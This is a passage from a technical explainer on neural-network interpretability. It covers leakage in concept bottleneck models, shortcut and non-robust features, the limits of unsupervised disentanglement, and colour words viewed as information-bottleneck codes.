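| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The concept layer did not worsen performance on the X-rays. It lowered accuracy on the birds by a few percentage points, and joint training recovered most of that loss. The bird labels are more uniform than real observations because Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. The 112 true attribute values then determine the species completely. A network could also recognise the species first and infer the attributes from it.

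### Correcting a concept by hand

The main attraction of the design is that people can intervene by replacing a predicted concept value with a chosen one and running the predictor again. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can set the bone spur value to "absent" and see how the predicted severity changes. Interventions also support explanations such as "if the model had not found the joint space too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". A probe can't support this kind of explanation, because finding a property in a layer doesn't show how to change that property alone.

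Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concept values with the true labels. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent models gained the most when all the concepts were correct, as expected, since their predictors had been trained on true values. But one joint model, trained on the X-rays with λ at 0.01, became slightly less accurate when given the true values, because its predictor had come to depend on concept scores that did not quite match their names.

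An intervention changes a number in the model and has no effect on the knee itself. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which might accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling could then improve its prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not treat the arthritis.

The benefit also depends on which concepts the corrections get right. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built artificial data about two types of robot, "Glorps" and "Drents", which differ in their body parts. A simulated expert and a language model each gave correct values for about 80% of the concepts. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, but the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed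 correcting.

### How a score carries more than its concept

If a concept layer works as intended, a model with only one concept should predict no better than that concept allows. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested this on the knee X-rays by training a separate model for each of the ten concepts, with a single unit in the concept layer. Predictors given the concept's true value had typical errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The jointly trained single-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, not far from the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts, so a unit named after one feature of the knee was carrying most of the information the model needed to grade the whole X-ray.

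This extra content is called leakage, which is information in a concept layer beyond what the named concepts' true values carry. A score can carry this extra information because it can take many values, whereas the concept is often just present or absent. Scores of 0.95 and 0.99 both mean that a bird almost certainly has a spotted wing, and the concept loss differs by only about 0.06 bits. A joint model could give 0.95 to one spotted species and 0.99 to another, and its predictor could learn to distinguish the species by these scores. The selectors in the previous section could encode an answer in their choice of pixel in much the same way.

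In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) constructed a case in which leakage is easy to calculate. Three independent numbers are each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the target is whether at least two are positive. The concept layer has units for the signs of the first two numbers but not the third. The first two signs determine the target when they agree, and the third determines it when they differ. The true values of the two concepts therefore provide 0.5 bits of the target's 1 bit of information. A predictor given those values had an AUROC (a ranking score where guessing gets 0.5) of 0.875, the highest score possible from them. A jointly trained model with the same two units reached 0.999. Each unit also predicted the third sign with an AUROC of about 0.75, although that sign is independent of the other two.

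Adding a third unit with no assigned concept did not fix this. Mahinpei and colleagues hoped that this unit would represent the missing sign and leave the other two free of information about it, but the third unit did not reliably correspond to the missing sign and sometimes held information about the other signs. Making the units uncorrelated did not help either, since uncorrelated units can still share information.

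Leakage can occur even when the encoder is trained without the target. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained an encoder on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both is always "no", so they give no information about whether a digit is odd or even. A predictor trained afterwards on the encoder's scores still got this right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each score reflects how far an image lies from the boundary between, say, "4" and "not 4", so it also carries information about what the image looks like. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, for instance. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most, and a classifier given only an image's position along that direction can separate odd from even with 86% accuracy.

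If the encoder made no mistakes, rounding the scores to "yes" or "no" would make every answer in this example "no". Rounding is less effective when there are many concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no answers to even a modest number of meaningless questions, each about whether an image falls on one side of a random plane, together contain a surprising amount of information about the image.

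Different models sometimes encode the extra information in similar ways. In informal experiments posted on a research forum, pairs of bird classifiers started from the same pretrained network but had separately initialised concept heads, which compute the scores. When the experimenter gave one model's scores to the other's predictor, the predictor could use much of the extra information, most of which seemed to be in the scores for concepts that are nearly always true or nearly always false. Models trained entirely from scratch did not share an encoding in this way.

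### Measuring leakage

Because the true concept values provide a baseline, leakage is easier to define than most of what networks hide. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, follows earlier work in separating two forms. Write Tⱼ for a unit and Cⱼ for the true value of its concept. There is task leakage if

I(Tⱼ;Y) > I(Cⱼ;Y)

and inter-concept leakage if, for some other concept k,

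I(Tⱼ;Cₖ) > I(Cⱼ;Cₖ)

These inequalities compare total information, so they can miss a leak when a unit predicts its own concept badly and loses as many bits about the target as it gains from other sources.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure based on accuracy. It takes the model's accuracy, subtracts the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the true concepts, and counts any surplus as leakage. In the odd-and-even example, the surplus is 19 percentage points. This measure detects only leakage that raises accuracy, and mistakes about the concepts can cancel out the gain.

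Skirzyński and colleagues use a test that needs no true labels. They replace each score with the model's own rounded answer, so 0.8 becomes 1 and 0.3 becomes 0. This changes none of the model's answers about the concepts, so if accuracy falls, the predictor was relying on something else in the scores. They applied the test to models of the robots with concepts labelled by CLIP or chosen by automated methods. Giving these models the true concept values usually made them less accurate, and rounding their own scores lowered accuracy about as much. In a standard concept model with CLIP's labels, a user who corrected every concept would have lowered accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%.

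Heat maps can show which part of an image a concept score depends on. When Margeloiu and colleagues drew them for the bird models, the score for wing pattern responded to the entire bird, and the score for leg colour did not respond to the legs. They acknowledge that existing heat-map methods may not suit concept layers. The labels could also explain these results. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that every photograph of a species in CUB has the same labels, so the labels are wrong for some pictures. If a branch hides a bird's legs, the label still gives their colour, and the encoder can predict it correctly only from other parts of the image. Labelling a concept as present only when it is visible avoids this problem.

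### Requiring a unit to hold nothing else

Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to concept training itself, which rewards each unit for encoding its concept but doesn't penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole photograph and still minimise the concept loss, as long as the concept could be recovered from the unit.

Their remedy is to add a penalty on I(Tⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information a unit holds about the input once its concept is known. They adapt the variational bound described earlier. Each unit receives Gaussian noise, and each concept value gets a fixed position: 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". With these choices, training minimises

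prediction loss + a · (concept loss) + γ · Σⱼ (Tⱼ − mⱼ)²

where mⱼ is the position for the concept's true value, and a and γ are weights. If two birds both have spotted wings, the unit should output 3 for both, whatever their species, size or background. Any consistent difference between their scores adds to the loss. The fixed positions also give interventions a clear meaning. In the bird models of Koh and colleagues, no score means exactly "present", so they set the unit to a high value from its usual range, the 95th percentile. Under the new penalty, "present" is simply 3.

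Almudévar and colleagues tested this on five data sets, deliberately leaving some relevant properties out of the concept list. These omitted properties are nuisances relative to the listed concepts, even though they may help to predict the target. For each one, N, they estimated

I(N;T|C) / H(N)

which is the share of the uncertainty about N that the concept layer removes beyond what the true concepts remove. The table gives the average share alongside the accuracy on the target, both as percentages.

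| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary concept model | Accuracy, strongest penalty | Nuisance, ordinary concept model | Nuisance, strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (artificial scenes) | 99.9 | 24.9 | 28.1 | 0.0 |
| Shapes3D (artificial rooms) | 100.0 | 30.1 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 73.8 | 70.5 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| CUB (birds) | 77.6 | 73.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1 | 88.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 |

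MPI3D is the clearest case. The target is an object's shape, and the concepts are the object's colour and size, the camera's height and the background colour. These concepts barely determine the shape, so models whose predictors receive only yes-or-no concept values are right 24.2% of the time. The ordinary concept model nevertheless named the shape almost perfectly and got every concept right. Someone who checked both might conclude that the model inferred the shape from the concepts. Under the strongest penalty, shape accuracy fell to about what the concepts allow, and the measured nuisance, the object's horizontal position, disappeared.

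The ordinary model may have scored 28.1% without using the position. Almudévar and colleagues filtered the data so that the concepts and the position together determine the shape. Once the concepts are known, the shape gives information about the position, so a layer that carried only the shape in addition to the concepts would score above zero. The concept model could have recognised the shape directly and stored it in the scores for colour and size.

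The nuisance measure can also make a serious leak look small. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, the average nuisance was only 2.5%, but the model identified the shape every time, although the concepts alone allow an accuracy of only about 30%. By the accuracy measure, that is a leak of about 70 percentage points. The nuisances were the colours of the floor and the wall, and each may be a weak predictor of the shape by itself even if together they help to determine it.

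On CIFAR-10, the remedy barely worked. The data set has ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and the concept list included 64 of the 143 attributes that an automated method had produced for it. The strongest penalty reduced the nuisance only from 18.5% to 17.6%. However, γ was only 0.5 for that penalty, compared with 5 on MPI3D, so a heavier penalty might have done more. Almudévar and colleagues say that complete removal remains difficult for highly varied data and may depend on the network's capacity. All the concept models also got about 15% of the CIFAR-10 concepts wrong, and mistakes can carry information too. For example, if a model tends to label blurred birds as having fur, a false "has fur" is a clue that the picture is blurred.

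*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* instead penalises all of I(X;T) while rewarding information about the target, and reports better results. On CUB, one version of this penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained model from 70.8% to 72.7%. On aPY, a more varied set of photographs, another version raised it from 79.7% to 86.0%. The results on AwA2 were mixed. An impurity score also fell on CUB, from 4.69 to 2.01. This score measures how much the units reveal about one another's concepts beyond what the true labels would.

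These gains are consistent with the losses that Almudévar and colleagues found. The full list of bird attributes determines the species, so a model can reduce leakage and become more accurate at once. The shortened lists left out information that the model could get only through leakage. When *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* removed the most predictive half of the bird concepts, the impurity score rose to 13.26 even with the penalty, compared with 16.29 for the ordinary model. Leaving concepts out added far more impurity than the penalty removed.

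The two penalties also target different information. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only information beyond the concept, whereas a penalty on I(X;T) applies equally to information about the concept itself. The reward for predicting the target also applies equally to leaked information, so on MPI3D the penalty and reward together could favour a unit named "colour" that also held the shape. It is also unclear whether compression produced the improvements. In some cases the ordinary concept models held less information about the input than the penalised ones, which the paper attributes to the ordinary models discarding useful information. Tests of six penalty weights were inconclusive.

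### Why an accurate model may need to leak

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A concept list is complete if I(Y;X|C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds almost nothing about the label Y once the concepts C are known. Few real lists are complete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will require. A list without "has scales", for example, may make it impossible to recognise reptiles. Kalampalikis and colleagues give a similar example from photographs of clothing, where "top" covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts and so doesn't distinguish them. A model restricted to an incomplete list can't be accurate, which Espinosa Zarlenga considers unacceptable for most uses.

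The proposal is to allow leakage but control where it goes. Suppose each unit or group of units Tⱼ has one part, T̄ⱼ, that an intervention overwrites, and another, Rⱼ, that it leaves alone. Let R stand for all the untouched parts together. Espinosa Zarlenga calls the leakage benign if two conditions hold approximately:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

I(Y;T̄ⱼ|Rⱼ,T₋ⱼ) ≈ I(Y;Cⱼ|C₋ⱼ)

where the subscript −j means all the concepts except j. Under the first condition, sufficiency, R supplies everything about the target that the concept list misses. Under the second, localisation, what a concept contributes to the prediction stays in the part that an intervention can change.

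In the example of the three signs, the two listed signs leave 0.5 bits of the target unexplained, and a free unit holding the third sign would supply exactly that. But this ideal arrangement fails a strict reading of the second condition. The first sign adds 0.31 bits about the target when only the second is known, but 0.5 bits when the third is also known, because the first then often decides the result. The definition therefore works better as a description of the aim than as an exact test.

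To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds an intervention loss to training:

L_int = average of −log q(y | T with every concept set to its true value)

In each training step, the predictor also sees the layer with the concept units corrected and the free parts left as they were. Since the true concepts are already there, the free parts can reduce this loss only by supplying something else about the target. If the predictor is flexible enough and interventions affect only the concept parts, the lowest possible loss is

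H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The data fix H(Y|C), so minimising the loss maximises the information about Y that R adds to C, as sufficiency requires. The loss does not directly enforce localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because networks tend to learn simpler solutions, and reading a concept from the unit where the correction appears is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

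The main experiment uses CUB with 22 of its 112 attributes. One model, trained independently, has only 22 units, one for each of these attributes. The other also has 500 free units and uses the intervention loss.

| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and 500 free units |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUROC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The leaky model was far more accurate than the concept-only model, predicted the concepts about as well, and gained more from interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each model's predictor used for each species. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, compared with 4.45 for two concept-only models that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the intervention loss, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the concept-only model. By the usual measures, the well-trained leaky model was hard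 to distinguish from one that researchers consider interpretable, and Espinosa Zarlenga asks why it should not count as interpretable.

### Accurate concepts, partial reasons

The experiment refutes the claim that leakage always makes interventions useless, but it is less convincing about explanation. Matching weights show that the two predictors rank the concepts similarly, but not how much the free units contribute in total. For example, five concept weights of 2 would add up to 10, while 500 free weights of 0.1 would add up to 50 without any of them appearing among the top five. The free units clearly mattered, because the leaky model was right and the concept-only model wrong on at least a quarter of the test photographs.

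A good response to interventions is also weaker evidence than it seems that a unit has learned its concept. An intervention tests what the predictor does with a correct value, not what the unit held before. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with the intervention loss but no concept loss, overwriting 22 of its units with true concept values. Its accuracy rose as more of these units were overwritten, as it does in a concept model. The units did come to resemble their concepts, but with an average AUROC of only 0.81.

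Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, so the user might as well have the more accurate leaky one. This conflates explaining a model's prediction with explaining what makes the bird a particular species. If a model uses only 22 concept values, those values and the weights fully explain its prediction, because anyone who has them can repeat the calculation. But they don't explain the species itself, which is why the model is so often wrong. The leaky model gets the species right more often, but the listed concepts no longer account for its predictions.

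Suppose the model correctly reports the same 22 attributes for two small brown birds, but calls one a song sparrow and the other a Lincoln's sparrow. The attributes may explain why it chose a sparrow over a gull in both cases, but not why it chose different sparrows. That difference must have come from the free units or from small variations in the scores. The user still learns which attributes the model found, roughly how each one affects the result, and what would happen if one were wrong. But if the deciding feature was the leaves behind the bird, the concept list wouldn't show it.

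Leaked information may also not help when it is needed. In one version of the robot task, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced the concept "pointy feet" with six specific types of foot, but the test included ten types. For robots with a type outside these six, the correct value of all six concepts was "no", so the concepts didn't show whether the feet were pointy or flat. Even with perfect corrections, a standard concept model was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the rest. Three more flexible designs could pass extra information around the concepts, but with perfect corrections none of them outperformed an ordinary network.

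One of the three, the concept embedding model, represents each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. Those numbers contained the missing foot shape. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet recovered it with 99% accuracy, while a probe trained on the familiar types, the only ones in the model's training data, was between 30% and 90% accurate. The model had leaked the right information in a form that its own predictor could not reliably use.

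Leakage in separate units is preferable to leakage inside the concept scores for practical reasons. Correcting a score destroys any other information it carried, but information in separate units survives the correction. Separate units also make the gap in the explanation visible. Kalampalikis and colleagues limit how much their model relies on such a side channel and measure how far its predictions depend on it. A developer could go further by rerunning the predictor with the free units held at their average values and flagging every prediction that changes. The check would be rough, since the predictor never trained on that combination of inputs, but a flag on the Lincoln's sparrow would warn the user that the 22 attributes had not been enough to choose it.

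## Predictive features that people do not recognise

Concept labels identify properties that people have words for. A bottleneck trained without them keeps whatever predicts the target in the fewest bits, even if nobody would think to look for it. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show horses and half show cows. A test of the animal's shape classifies 90% of each correctly, so it provides 0.531 bits of information about the label. One photographer's faint watermark appears in the corner of 95% of the horse pictures and 5% of the cow pictures, so it provides 0.714 bits.

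If a channel can pass only one yes-or-no answer, about either the shape or the watermark, the best code under the information bottleneck objective keeps the watermark. Each answer takes 1 bit to send, but the watermark gives more information about the label. Combining the two tests into a single yes-or-no answer would not help if their errors are independent, because the watermark is more often right when they disagree. A channel that sent both answers would hold 0.829 bits about the label, so the shape would add only 0.115 bits. The code discards nearly everything in the photograph and keeps something highly relevant to the label, but a person who saw a unit separate horses from cows would probably guess that it detects horses rather than the watermark.

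The watermark is also easier to detect than the animal's shape, but the objective does not account for this. Checking a corner takes a few pixels, whereas testing the shape means finding the animal, tracing its edges and comparing its proportions. Each test yields one bit, and the objective penalises both bits equally. If both tests were right 95% of the time, they would score equally, and which one the network used would depend on how it trains.

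### Training favours easy features

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created such ties on purpose. Their images showed objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and in some data sets two of these properties always went together, so either was enough to predict the label. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and used linear probes to read the properties from the upper layers. When colour and shape went together, colour was much easier to read, and shape was easier to read than texture. This order matched how easily a probe could read each property from an untrained network. In AlexNet, the less readable property was sometimes harder to read after training than before, although it predicted the label perfectly.

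A network can even rely more on an easy feature than on a more predictive one. In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list encoded an easy feature, which a single weighted sum could extract, and the other half encoded a hard feature, which no single weighted sum could extract. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network still relied more on the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time and so provided 0.278 bits of information about it, about half as many as the hard feature. An information bottleneck limited to one feature would have kept the hard one.

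The network had only 256 training examples, and the amount of data matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference with a different kind of compression, which counts the cost of describing the rule itself:

total bits = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

Here N is the number of training examples. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty about each label, while a rule based on shape takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.3 bits. The colour rule has the smaller total up to 5,000 examples, and the shape rule does after that. To estimate how many bits a rule takes to describe, Marty and colleagues train networks on data in which only one feature is informative and add up the extra prediction loss before the network has learned it. By this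 measure, a rule is simple if a given kind of network learns it from few examples.

They tested the theory by training networks to tell low handwritten digits from high ones. Each image also had a colour and a watermark that were linked to the label. These watermarks were harder to use than the photographer's mark because they came from a bank of random patterns that the network had to memorise. As the data grew, networks switched from colour to the digit's shape in one setting, and from shape to the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many settings, though real networks changed over gradually where the theory predicts a sudden switch. More data can therefore stop networks from using one misleading feature and lead them to use another.

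In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used features whose difficulty is easy to control. Each feature is a parity, meaning whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions of a string is odd or even. A parity is always one bit, but longer strings make the positions harder to learn. Paren combined five easy parities, each matching the label 60% of the time (0.03 bits of information about the label), with a harder one that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, multilayer perceptrons (plain layered networks) and transformers both struggled to use the perfect feature once its string reached 10 bits, or 14 bits when the easy features were only 2 bits long. With unlimited new examples, the perceptrons improved, but the transformers often did worse.

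That last result doesn't fit a theory based only on the amount of data. In a simpler test with a fixed number of training steps, Paren's transformer learned a single parity rule on 16-bit strings from 8,000 repeated examples, but failed on strings longer than 10 bits when every example was new. Paren attributes the failure to slower training, since extra examples can't make the rule harder to infer. The feature a network keeps can therefore depend on when training stops.

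A shortcut is a feature that is easy to learn and works on the training data but fails elsewhere. Ease and predictiveness are partly linked, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available to a network as its correlation with the true label rose. Shortcuts are also hard to trace to one part of a network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that earlier blocks of layers typically helped to encode the shortcut, while later blocks lost the feature the network was supposed to learn. A bottleneck near the end of such a network may therefore receive little information about the intended feature, such as shape.

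### Learning from labels that look wrong

Some predictive features are too faint for people to see even when someone points them out, unlike a watermark. A tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can make a classifier call a dog a cat, although people notice no difference. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that many of these changes alter features that really do predict the label.

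For a label y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst change δ that an attacker may make:

useful: E[y · f(x)] > 0

robust: E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Suppose a fine pattern of pixels has an average value of +0.01 in pictures of dogs and −0.01 in pictures of cats, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each group. A classifier that uses only the sign of this value is right 97.7% of the time, but lowering the value by 0.02 would make it label a typical dog picture as a cat. Mutual information doesn't depend on a feature's scale, so this pattern has more mutual information with the label than an easily visible feature that is right 90% of the time.

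To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training image and changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the image to that class. They then labelled the image with the new class, so a person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". In one version of the experiment they picked the new class at random, and in the other they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on normal images with correct labels.

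| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The fixed rule gives the strongest evidence, although its scores are lower. With random classes, the changes may leave faint traces of visible features that help a little, as Gabriel Goh found in a follow-up analysis. With the fixed rule, the visible features predict the wrong class. A network that had learned to label anything dog-shaped as a cat would misclassify normal pictures of dogs, so the network must have learned a good deal from the invisible changes.

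These scores measure how well a classifier can do using only such features, not how much an ordinary classifier depends on them. In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly resistant network, which suggests that an ordinary classifier's weakness comes largely from features in its data. They also trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. The designs that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by changes made to deceive a different network, as one would expect if the networks had picked up the same faint patterns.

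*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are useful at all. The altered images came from supervised classifiers, so the evidence is strongest for networks of that kind.

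Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as a model relies on predictive features that people do not recognise, its explanations can't be both faithful and meaningful to people. This seems right for the part of a prediction that depends on those features. For example, a heat map could correctly mark a dog's ear as the source of information while the network was using a texture in the fur that nobody can see.

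### When compression removes a shortcut

A compression penalty can remove some misleading features. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) work out which ones in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. In their simplest example, an image has one bit for the animal's shape and one for the background. The shape determines the label exactly, and the background matches the shape, say, 90% of the time. A classifier that gives the background some weight still makes no mistakes if it gives the shape more weight, so training accuracy can't distinguish it from a classifier that uses only the shape. A compression penalty favours the shape-only classifier, because a code for both features takes 1.47 bits and a code for the shape takes 1. A code for the background also takes 1 bit, but it gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

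Compression drops the background because it is redundant once the shape is known. In Kudo's experiments, label smoothing also made networks less sensitive to redundant features.

In another example, the shape consists of two bits, and the label depends on whether they differ, with some random exceptions. A spurious feature copies the label, including the exceptions, but with a few errors. If the exceptions affect 10% of labels and the copying errors 5%, the figures match those for the horses and cows. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the two shape bits take more information to send than the spurious bit, so compression excludes them. An encoder could avoid sending the extra information by comparing the two bits and sending only whether they differ. Compression would still favour the spurious feature, because it predicts the label better and takes the same amount of information to send.

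Data from several sources can help in this second case. If a watermark is 95% reliable for one photographer and 70% for another, while the shape is equally reliable for both, the best predictor based on the watermark differs between the two sources. Invariant risk minimisation, which Ahuja and colleagues build on, accepts only representations for which the same predictor is best for every source, so it rules out the watermark even if nobody has noticed it.

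For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that compression is enough when the intended features contain everything the input reveals about the label, provided the classes are clearly separated and the intended features stay within the range seen in training. When the intended features contain only part of that information, compression alone fails. They prove for linear regression that requiring a single best predictor succeeds in that case, with or without compression. The table gives their results for neural networks on test images in which the misleading feature no longer works as it did in training. The first two rows are for versions of the coloured digits, the third is for photographs of wild animals in unfamiliar places, and the fourth is for photographs of everyday objects.

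| Data | What the intended feature reveals | Ordinary training | Compression | Single best predictor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, clean labels | Everything | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Digits, noisy labels | Part | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | Everything (assumed) | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | Everything (assumed) | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

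On the digits with noisy labels, the 50.2% reached with compression is no better than chance, because the label has only two values, though it is much better than the result without compression. The experiments also penalised the variance of the representation, a rough stand-in for its information content. Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both methods together, since people rarely know which kind of data they have. The researchers think most data labelled by people is of the first kind, with exceptions such as blurred photographs, where a labeller may use the background to guess the object.

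People may have no name for a feature that passes all these tests. Ilyas and colleagues found faint patterns that predicted the labels of ordinary test images well, and a feature can be equally reliable in every source without meaning anything to a person.

### The data do not single out separate factors

Even if a representation holds only things that people care about, such as an object's size and brightness, people could still find its units unreadable if each one mixed the two. Many researchers hoped that a network could learn from unlabelled images to keep such factors apart, or "disentangle" them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that this is impossible without further assumptions.

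Let z₁ be size and z₂ brightness, independent of each other and both following the standard Gaussian distribution. Now define two mixtures:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are also independent and follow the same distribution, and together they determine size and brightness exactly. Either pair can therefore serve as the basic factors of the images. Both choices produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a method that uses only images can't determine which is right. If its units match size and brightness, they are mixtures of u₁ and u₂, and vice versa.

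In the Gaussian case, rotating the two axes leaves the distribution unchanged. The theorem states that for two or more independent factors that vary continuously, there are infinitely many reversible ways to mix them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same. A prediction target may not distinguish the original factors from the mixed ones either, since a flexible predictor can undo the mixing.

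The result doesn't rule out success on real images, which may have structure that a well-chosen method can use. Locatello and colleagues therefore trained more than 12,000 networks on seven data sets with known factors. They compared six methods, all based on the variational autoencoder, which sends an image through a noisy bottleneck and reconstructs it. One method strengthened the usual compression penalty. Another widened the channel gradually so the encoder could learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improved the reconstruction.

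The strength of the penalty and the random starting weights mattered more than the choice of method. Some networks separated the factors well, but Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to identify those networks without labelled factors. Reusing settings that had worked on another data set did not solve this problem. Making the units statistically independent was not a reliable remedy either. Most methods removed correlations from the noisy values sent through the channel. But the averages of those values, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally became more correlated as the penalty grew.

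### Attaching names to units

The data alone don't determine which units a person would recognise, so Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, call a representation aligned if a person could transfer the names of their own concepts to its units without changing what the names mean. They picture a person with a set of knobs, each controlling one property of the input, such as an object's size or colour. The person turns one knob at a time, watches the units, and gives a unit the name of the knob that moves it.

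In the simplest case, where each property can change without affecting the others, every unit that is meant to be readable must have the form

Tⱼ = μⱼ(G, Nⱼ)

where G is a single property that the person understands and Nⱼ is independent noise. The function μⱼ must also be monotonic on average, which means that as the property increases, the unit's expected value always rises or always falls.

Disentanglement covers only the first requirement, that a unit respond to one property. Suppose a unit responds only to size, but gives 7 for a small object, 2 for a medium one and 5 for a large one. Someone changing the object's size would find it hard to predict the unit's next value. If there were hundreds of sizes with values scrambled like this, they might not realise that the unit measures size. The second requirement excludes such codes.

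The definition still allows a lot of noise. A unit could satisfy it even if its average value rose only very slightly with size and its value varied enormously from one picture to the next, but a person could learn almost nothing from such a unit. Marconato and colleagues allow the second condition to be tightened to suit the application, and a useful version of the definition would also need to limit the noise.

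The names of a network's units have to come from people at some point. If the network learned its units without labels, someone must collect or construct examples with known concept values, run them through the network, and look for units that match. If it trained on concept labels, the names come with the labels, but users should still check that the units match what they mean by the words. "Intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but useless in one for a patient. A person's concepts also don't have to match the physical causes of an image. Most people can recognise a ripe apple by its redness without knowing the biology that produced the colour.

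Labelling every concept in a layer does not always keep other information out of its units. Marconato and colleagues describe an encoder trained to identify the shape and size of a white figure that always appeared in the centre of the image. When the figure later appeared near the edges, a predictor could use the shape and size units to tell, better than chance, whether it was closer to the top right or the bottom left. This is leakage, which they prove cannot occur in a fully aligned representation. Because the figure's position never changed during training, the encoder was not trained to ignore it. The labelled examples therefore also need to vary the properties that a unit should ignore.

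By this definition, a unit that detects the photographer's watermark could be perfectly aligned, because it responds to one property and anyone who has noticed the mark can name it. But a person looking for a match would probably start with knobs for the animal's shape, size and colour. In ordinary photographs the shape and the watermark change together, so the unit would seem to follow the shape. The person would have to think of the watermark and add it to a picture of a cow to discover that the unit follows the watermark instead.

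## How human categories compare with efficient compressions

A network that relies on a watermark has compressed its input into something people would not think to name. People also compress when they use words. "Blue" covers many shades, so a listener can picture roughly the right colour but not the exact shade. If ordinary words are efficient compressions in the information bottleneck's sense, a bottleneck with the right target might produce categories people already use.

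### Colour words as a code

*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea on colour. In its model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says a word, and a listener tries to picture the same colour. The input X is the speaker's impression of the colour, the representation T is the word, and the target Y is the colour itself. An efficient vocabulary minimises the usual information bottleneck objective.

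The speaker's impression is slightly blurred. Zaslavsky and colleagues represent it as a Gaussian cloud in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. The width of the cloud is a distance at which people can comfortably tell two colours apart. The listener averages the clouds of all the colours for which the speaker might have used the word. The information that the word carries about the colour is then

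I(T;Y) = I(X;Y) − average KL[speaker's impression ‖ listener's reconstruction]

so the most informative words are those that bring the listener's picture closest to the speaker's.

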